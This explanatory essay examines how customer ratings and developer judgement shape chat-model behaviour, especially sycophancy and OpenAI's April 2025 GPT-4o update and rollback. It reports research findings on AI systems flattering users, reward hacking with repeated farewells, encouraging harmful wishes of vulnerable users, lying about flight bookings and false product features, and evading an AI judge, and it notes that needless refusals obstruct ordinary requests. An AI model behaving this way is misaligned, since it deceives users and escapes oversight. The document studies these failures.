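# Customer demand and developers' own judgement in deciding how AI models behave

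## What customers want and what developers decide

Companies that sell AI chat models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, decide how those models behave, including how warm or blunt their answers are, how readily they disagree with users, and which requests they decline. Customers express their views on these choices through ratings, complaints and spending. Customers and developers often want the same thing, such as correct arithmetic. They disagree when many customers like something that the developer considers bad for those customers or for other people, or when the developer insists on something that customers have good reason to dislike.

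Two episodes at OpenAI in 2025 show how hard it can be to tell what customers want. In April the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and their impulses. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Yet the users who tried it in a small test before its release had liked it, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account of the failure. (Sycophancy, in this field, means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.) In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Users complained again, many of them because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

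### How a chat model gets its behaviour

Developers first train a chat model on a large amount of text, and it learns to predict how a passage continues. The model can then continue almost any passage in almost any voice, whether an insult on a forum or a doctor's advice. Developers choose the text, but at this stage the model has little consistent manner of its own.

The manner comes mostly from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. Somebody has to decide what an ideal response looks like, and if the examples hedge or apologise a great deal, the model will too. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training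 adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The signals OpenAI lists cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. (Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude.)

These signals can conflict, so their relative weights matter a great deal. In the simplest form, an answer's total reward is a weighted sum:

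R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and take just two signals, accuracy and user approval, with invented numbers. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60. The crossover comes when the weight on approval passes about 0.44. The users and the answers are the same throughout; only the developer's weights have moved.

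Before release, the company tests the candidate model. OpenAI's tests include fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety checks and a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The company also decides which results can stop a launch.

Developers can change a finished model's manner without new training by editing its system prompt. This is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and users usually never see it. Editing it is quick. In April 2025 OpenAI used a new system prompt as a stopgap late on a Sunday night, while the full rollback to the earlier version took about 24 hours. Businesses that build products on a model also write their own system prompts, within the developer's limits.

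The company also picks the default model, which people get if they never open the menu, and decides how long older models stay available. It can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year in ChatGPT.

Customer demand can affect a model's behaviour in several ways. Developers can use customers' ratings as a reward signal in training, reactions in an A/B test can decide whether a change launches, and public complaints can lead a company to change a system prompt or a default within days. In every case, someone at the company has chosen to use that evidence and how much weight to give it.

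### Who the customers are and what they pay for

Free users still benefit the developer. Their ratings can be used in training, some of them later subscribe, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free tier and its low-cost Go plan. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Claude plans for individuals cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing. Because the fee is flat, an extra conversation uses computing power and earns the developer nothing directly, so it needs subscribers to renew.

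Businesses that build on a model mostly pay by the token, which is a fragment of a word, so each extra task brings in revenue for the developer. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes. These businesses also strongly want the next version to behave like the last one, and the model not to refuse harmless requests halfway through a job. Governments buy through negotiated contracts and, unlike other customers, can also regulate the seller.

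OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts for July to September 2026 show roughly how much money is involved. Dina (2026) compiled the figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* from press reports about OpenAI and from Anthropic's filing.

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
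| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The revenue gap is probably narrower than it looks, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Margins are a better guide to the pressure on each company. On its adjusted measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its annualised revenue, which projects the latest sales pace over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges; with those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

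Business customers now bring in most of the money. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they passed half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. At Anthropic, usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra. That split only roughly shows who the customers are, since companies also buy subscriptions and individual programmers also pay by usage.

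Anthropic's revenue is also very concentrated. More than 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of its revenue over the twelve months to September. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average large customer brought in about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, so losing one large customer costs as much as losing more than 9,000 small ones. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Such customers can switch to other providers. "The risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models is existential," the technology executive Matt Rogers told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

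Both of OpenAI's reversals in 2025 concerned the consumer product, although from these numbers one would expect developers to listen to large businesses far more than to individuals. This may be partly because consumers complain in public, where journalists and investors can read the complaints. Popularity with consumers also helps developers sell to employers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and Blake argues that companies adopt a tool more easily when their staff already use it at home. Customers can therefore have much more influence on how models behave than their share of revenue would suggest.

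### Approval, use and considered preference

In the earlier business plan example, a man wants to leave his job and open a shop selling phone cases. He will put in his savings and $20,000 borrowed from his sister. He forecasts 200 sales a day on a street where about 300 people walk past. He asks a chat model for feedback on the plan.

He gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that praises his courage and suggests names for the shop. The thumbs-up measures momentary approval, which is how much he likes the answer as he reads it. A candid answer, pointing out that two out of every three passers-by would have to buy a phone case, may well get a thumbs-down.

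Whether he comes back is a separate question. He might return to the flattering model every evening for slogans and encouragement, or to the candid one because it caught an expensive mistake. He might also drop the candid one for a rival that praises his idea. Repeated use reflects more of his experience than a single rating does, but the number of visits alone doesn't show why he returned or left.

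His considered preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and had thought them over. He would almost certainly want to hear about the 300 passers-by before he signs a lease, even if he doesn't enjoy hearing it. This doesn't mean that the model or its maker knows better than he does how he should live. Once the forecast is corrected, he may still prefer a risky shop to a safe job. The most useful answer then helps him find a cheaper lease, and continuing to lecture him about risk would also fail him.

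Even if the man would knowingly take the gamble, some of the money at risk is his sister's, and she never sees or rates the conversation. Developers can't learn how a model affects third parties from any user's preferences, even carefully considered ones. A related problem arises when the person who pays isn't the person who reads the answers. If a bank used the same model at its loan desk, the bank would be the customer, and it might be content for the man to borrow more.

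Considered preference matters more than approval and use, but it is harder to measure. A user can give a thumbs-up with one tap, and the company's logs record return visits. To learn about considered preference, a developer has to give people the missing facts or ask them again weeks later, when some will have forgotten the advice and others will judge it by how the shop turned out. The user data that OpenAI described collecting in its A/B tests in 2025 measured approval and use: thumbs up and down, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of usage.

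### What independent judgement means

A developer exercises independent judgement, as the term is used here, when it decides how a model behaves for reasons other than customer demand and keeps to that decision even when doing so is to its disadvantage. It can still listen to customers. Their complaints are evidence, often the best available, that an answer was wrong or a refusal unnecessary, but the developer has to judge what each complaint shows. An outsider can't tell whether customers or the developer decided when both want the same thing, so the informative cases are those where they want different things.

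Developers' judgement can be mistaken. Staff who test a model all day may not know what it is like to depend on it, and a rule they write to prevent a rare harm can obstruct thousands of ordinary requests. Their judgement can also be self-serving in ways that outsiders can't easily see. A refusal may protect the user or the company, which might otherwise face a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline. Retiring an old model may improve safety, but it also frees computing power.

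It can be hard to tell whether a developer enforces its rules out of principle or commercial interest. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or terms of service. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 and $2.3 billion, which the company would apparently lose by enforcing its rules in full. Fried notes that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, the practice of querying a model on a huge scale in order to train another one. A company has an obvious commercial reason to stop distillation, whatever its principles.

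Law and ownership also affect developers' judgement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This duty leaves it a good deal of room to decide how much each counts. Its stockholders have included the public since November 2026, and it priced its first offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 while it raises money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

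### The claim that the goals coincide

Developers would need much less independent judgement if the same choices both served customers well and earned money from them. On 4 August 2025, a few days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI told users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, "Our goals are aligned with yours." It argued that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

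This argument has some merit, because a subscription is a better test of a model's usefulness than a thumbs-up. People pay for it, can reconsider every month, and can easily switch to a rival. The test should work best for users who soon find out whether the help was good, such as programmers, who will cancel if their code keeps crashing.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that people who return have had real help. Real help may bring people back, but so can habit, flattery, loneliness or an employer's choice of software. The man with the phone-case shop may subscribe for a year because of bad advice. OpenAI came close to conceding the point when it acknowledged, in the same statement, that an update that spring had made the model too agreeable and that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A person who has become dependent on a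 chatbot is likely to be among its most regular daily users. The argument also leaves out third parties, and it applies only loosely to people who never subscribe.

OpenAI used its own judgement as well as market demand. It announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a question like whether to leave a boyfriend rather than give them an answer. It had worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging sensitive conversations. It also proposed to test itself by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Developers have to apply that test themselves, since subscription numbers can't show whether they have passed it.

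The claim can be at least partly tested. A change to a model that raised ratings, return visits or subscriptions but left people worse off by their own later judgement would count against it. If people given both a flattering model and a candid one gradually came to choose the candid one after living with the results, that would support it.

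## How users' ratings train a model to please

A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited set of ratings and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict them. This model scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning, in place of human raters. The chat model therefore learns to write answers with high predicted ratings, and any habit the raters share, such as a liking for agreement, can carry over into the predictions.

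### From ratings to rewards

Most rating data consists of comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn these picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A and B are the two answers, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The scores r(A) and r(B) come from the preference model, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the preference model on many thousands of pairs until the formula assigns high probabilities to the answers that raters picked.

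If 60% of raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one, the formula implies that the flattering answer's score is about 0.41 higher. The raters may have enjoyed the praise, shared the user's mistake or found the answer easier to read, but the preference model's training data records only which answer they chose.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another. The AI researcher Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings from single answers, which is unusual but workable.

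Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards, with a penalty that stops the chat model from straying too far from its earlier version. The whole process goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from its ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The probabilities are the chat model's chances of writing a given answer before and after training, ∝ means "in proportion to", r is the answer's reward, and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows why small differences in reward can matter so much.

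### How a small weight changes the answer

In the business-plan example, changing the weights made the flattering answer win. A second invented example shows how far training can magnify a narrow win. A candid answer scores 0.8 on a primary reward, which covers qualities such as accuracy and safety, and 0.5 on predicted user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.9 on approval. If the two weights sum to 1, the candid answer wins when the weight on approval is below one third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

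Even a lead of 0.04 can greatly change how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the model gave each answer half the time before training, and β is 50. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the trained model gives the candid answer about 98% of the time, but at a weight of 0.4 it gives the flattering answer about 88% of the time.

Because the weights sum to 1, giving more weight to approval leaves less for the primary reward. OpenAI believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 had a similar effect, weakening the primary reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

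Meta published an experiment of this kind with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The three weights don't sum to 1, and each reward had its own set of prompts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

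| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about one answer in a thousand, so a 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. At the same time, the helpfulness score, which predicts the judgement of paid annotators, fell by 16%, and safety scores also fell. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the model's tone became bubblier.

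The "bye" column shows how a reward can go wrong even when nobody wants flattery. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so farewells had collected twice as many hearts as the average message. The chat model therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds an easily produced feature that goes along with high scores and produces more of it. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals, which users seldom reward.

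### Whether raters prefer agreement

Evidence that ratings favour agreement goes back to an Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, other things being equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but its influence was modest, since no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

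The same team wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chat model at the time, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred an explained correction to the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly picked the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from being fooled than from wanting to hear agreement.

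Agreeing with a user is often right, as when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore labelled whether each user's claim was valid before testing whether raters favoured agreement with it (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They used an AI grader, which matched human labels more than 90% of the time, on about 42,000 examples from three sets of ratings. The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

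| Set of ratings | Who rated | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it. This suggests that people do not always reward flattery. But the Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken moral claims is large, and those raters were judging answers to their own messages.

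That may be the reason. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture this, and suggest that a person who holds a false belief will tend to pick the answer that agrees with it. The man with the phone-case shop is in this position when he rates feedback on his own plan. The three sets of ratings fit this idea but can't show that it's right, because they also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A direct test would have users and strangers rate the same answers.

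### How training strengthens a weak preference

A slight average preference can still have large effects, because training works prompt by prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

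They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates produced more sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. The same reward can thus make a model more candid on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an overall average would hide that increase.

Average ratings can also hide harm to vulnerable users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users discussed their problems as if with a therapist, and some approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot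 learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The users were simulated, and their approval was cruder than most real people's would be. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce when a few users reward harmful answers, but not how often that happens in a commercial product.

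Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. When the prompt included a claim like "I think the answer is B", even untuned models, which had only learned from bulk text, shifted towards B, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. When the user objected to an answer the model had already given, the untuned models that the team could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than the untuned model it came from. In the two families with intermediate versions, this was already true after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used. Training on preferences then made one family give in more often and the other less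 often.

Developers can also create a preference for agreement without human ratings. For half of the preference data used to train the open model OLMo 3, its developers had a large model write every "preferred" answer and a tiny one write every "rejected" answer, expecting OLMo 3 to learn quality from the difference. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the preference stage raised OLMo 3's rate of doing this from 12% to 32%. When they swapped the labels on the two models' answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

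Blank and colleagues looked for the examples responsible and couldn't find them. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in during any of them. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples barely helped. The signal seems to be small differences spread across the dataset, so a developer who reads the data looking for flattery may see nothing wrong. But the effect depends on the training recipe. In Tülu 3, another open model, the original preference-training stage slightly reduced caving.

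### What ratings get right

Ratings can still be useful. People complain about real errors, and OpenAI wrote even after the failed update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A user who runs code and gets an error message knows something that an outside rater can't see by reading the answer.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much such complaints help. The researchers took real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked a model to improve the answer with or without seeing the objection. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the objection and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. But the judge was much more reliable when the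 researchers planted errors themselves, and the same pattern appeared. Complaints raised the large model's rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

These were written complaints, which carry far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers also had to drop about half of the complaints because they expressed personal wishes that other users wouldn't share, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from training on similar material. Its examples include users praising a model after tricking it into breaking its safety rules.

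Complaints therefore look like better evidence than praise, provided that someone checks whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. Developers skip that check when they feed thumbs-down ratings straight into the reward.

### Why the remedies are partial

Better raters would help with questions of fact. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and had different judges choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth still did so about 25% of the time, presumably because the model had written no truthful answer. Experts who can check facts should fall between the two. But they cost much more than users, who rate for free, and they can't see what an individual user needs or how the advice will turn out.

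Raters can judge the outcome of a conversation if they wait to see it before rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, with a language model playing the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given once the customer had found out whether the purchase met the need. Two hundred people then tried the chatbots and rated them at both points, on a scale from 1 to 5.

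Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained on later ratings. Once people knew what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Liang and colleagues based the regret rate on whether buyers returned the item, and it was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

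This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least where users can quickly learn whether the advice was right. A shopper can check at once whether a television has the right resolution, but career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and a developer who simulates those years relies on the simulation's predictions. The gain also carried over only weakly to a general test of sycophancy, where the score fell from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

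A developer can also subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model agree with false claims more often than it did before. In the invented example with approval's weight at 0.4, that penalty is 0.04, equal to the flattering answer's lead. Training would then leave the two answers as likely as they were at the start, so the model would still flatter half the time.

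Penalizing a model for agreeing with false claims also requires the developer to know which claims are false and to detect agreement automatically, although people can agree by hinting or leaving something out. The model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. If the same penalty were applied when the user's claim is true, it would teach the model to be contrary.

Training against a written standard replaces the rater with an AI judge that scores answers by stated rules. Even a short instruction can help. Claude 2's preference model chose less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the text it read. But the wording of a standard can also make a model agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI turn appealing values like empathy and social harmony into scoring rules, then trained a small model on them.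 The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained on rules that stressed these values than on rules that played them down. The team had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

AI judges also miss some problems. In real cases where only the complaint had led to a fix, the judge in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Williams and colleagues used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one variant giving it a constitution-like set of principles. This helped in some settings, but in another, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed flight bookings stopped lying and began talking users out of travelling, which the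 judge was less likely to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes a more theoretical proposal that does not use the judge's opinion of each answer. It adapts the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method in which respondents give an answer and also predict what others will answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, honest answers receive higher rewards on average than sycophantic ones when the group of responses is large enough. The proof does not establish what training on these rewards would lead to.

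Finally, some sycophancy appears only after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user directly before the question, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the scoring rules. A developer who tests a model only on questions without a user profile would miss this increase.

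## How a flattering GPT-4o update passed its launch review

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, some staff who tried it by hand thought something was wrong with it. Users in a small A/B test liked it, and OpenAI followed their preference. The company described this decision in its account of 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), revisits the decision, drawing on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

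### What went into the update

To update ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately, combines the ones that look good, and then evaluates the combined model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. The feedback change was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

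Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have produced the sycophancy. This can happen in the earlier invented example, where the flattering answer wins once user approval carries more than a third of the total weight. Suppose the weight on approval starts at 0.2, and two separate changes each add 0.1. Engineers who test either change alone will see the candid answer still win, by 0.71 to 0.69, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

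It is uncertain how much user ratings contributed to the update's sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams reviewed the update's components and found that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more tentative, saying it believed the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift and that it had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Training the same update again without the new reward and comparing the two models would test this directly, but OpenAI's account describes no such experiment.

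It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published in the week of the rollback, presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. In the longer account a few days later, OpenAI wrote that the April update had introduced a reward based on them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to choose training examples.

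### How the review went

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times.

Return visits had become important at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and became head of ChatGPT that year, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and he recalled them asking why it would matter whether people used the product.

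Some of OpenAI's other tests could block a launch, but they covered different problems. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. No launch test measured sycophancy, so a model that was far too agreeable with well-meaning users could pass them all. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

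The gap was odd because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The remaining safeguard was the hands-on session, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check". Experienced model designers talk to the new version at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

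OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' bad feeling about the update was enough reason to hold it back, even though it had good test scores and test users liked it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The experts had no score to support their unease, and OpenAI wrote that some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. People who have used one version for months may at first dislike any change in its manner. If their impressions could stop every launch, a few employees would decide, based on their own taste, how the model talks to hundreds of millions of people.

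But the A/B result was weak evidence against this worry. If users enjoy flattery, they should rate a flattering model well and return to it more often, so HH's success was to be expected if the experts were right. To settle the question, OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as a test that presented bad plans and mistaken claims to both HH and the previous version and compared how often each endorsed them. Outside researchers had been publishing tests of this kind since at least 2023, and running one would have taken far less work than the update itself.

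### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was lavishing praise on them and calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

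OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It started the full rollback on Monday 28 April. That day, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at its San Francisco offices to find out what had gone wrong.

OpenAI first explained the difference between the public's reaction and the test group's by saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that is pleasant in one answer may become tiresome by the twentieth. The people who complained could also compare their conversations. A user in an A/B test sees only his own, and may well believe the chatbot when it calls his idea brilliant. On social media he can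 see that it also praises bad ideas, such as a café that serves soggy cereal, when other people suggest them.

The average user may never have turned against HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither of OpenAI's posts includes figures showing that ratings or return visits fell after the release. If most people still liked the update, the A/B test had measured their approval correctly, and OpenAI withdrew a popular product because a minority had persuaded it that the product was bad. The rollback would then be a better example of independent judgement than it first appears, although the public ridicule must have made the decision easier.

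### What rests on unnamed sources

OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had doubts about the update and that it launched anyway because of positive signals from users. The Times reporting adds detail to this central fact, some of it only from people the paper doesn't name.

| Point | OpenAI's account | Times reporting | Basis of the Times reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users also returned to HH daily more often | Four unnamed employees |
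| Hands-on testing | To some testers the model "felt" slightly off | The Model Behavior team thought HH was off | One unnamed member of the team |
| Warning about sycophancy | Hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it | The team opened a Slack channel to discuss it | Three unnamed employees |
| Restored version | More balanced than the update | Also sycophantic | Altman's public post on X |

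The accounts are hardest to reconcile on the warning about sycophancy. OpenAI overruled a specific and correct diagnosis if the Model Behavior team was already discussing sycophancy by name in an internal Slack channel before the launch, but a much weaker warning if testers had only a vague sense that the tone was wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Slack channel before the launch in their narrative but don't date it. Both accounts might also be literally true, since a discussion on Slack may not count as flagging an issue in formal testing.

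Three employees agree about the channel, which is fairly good evidence that it existed. It is unclear from either account whether the people who approved the launch had read it.

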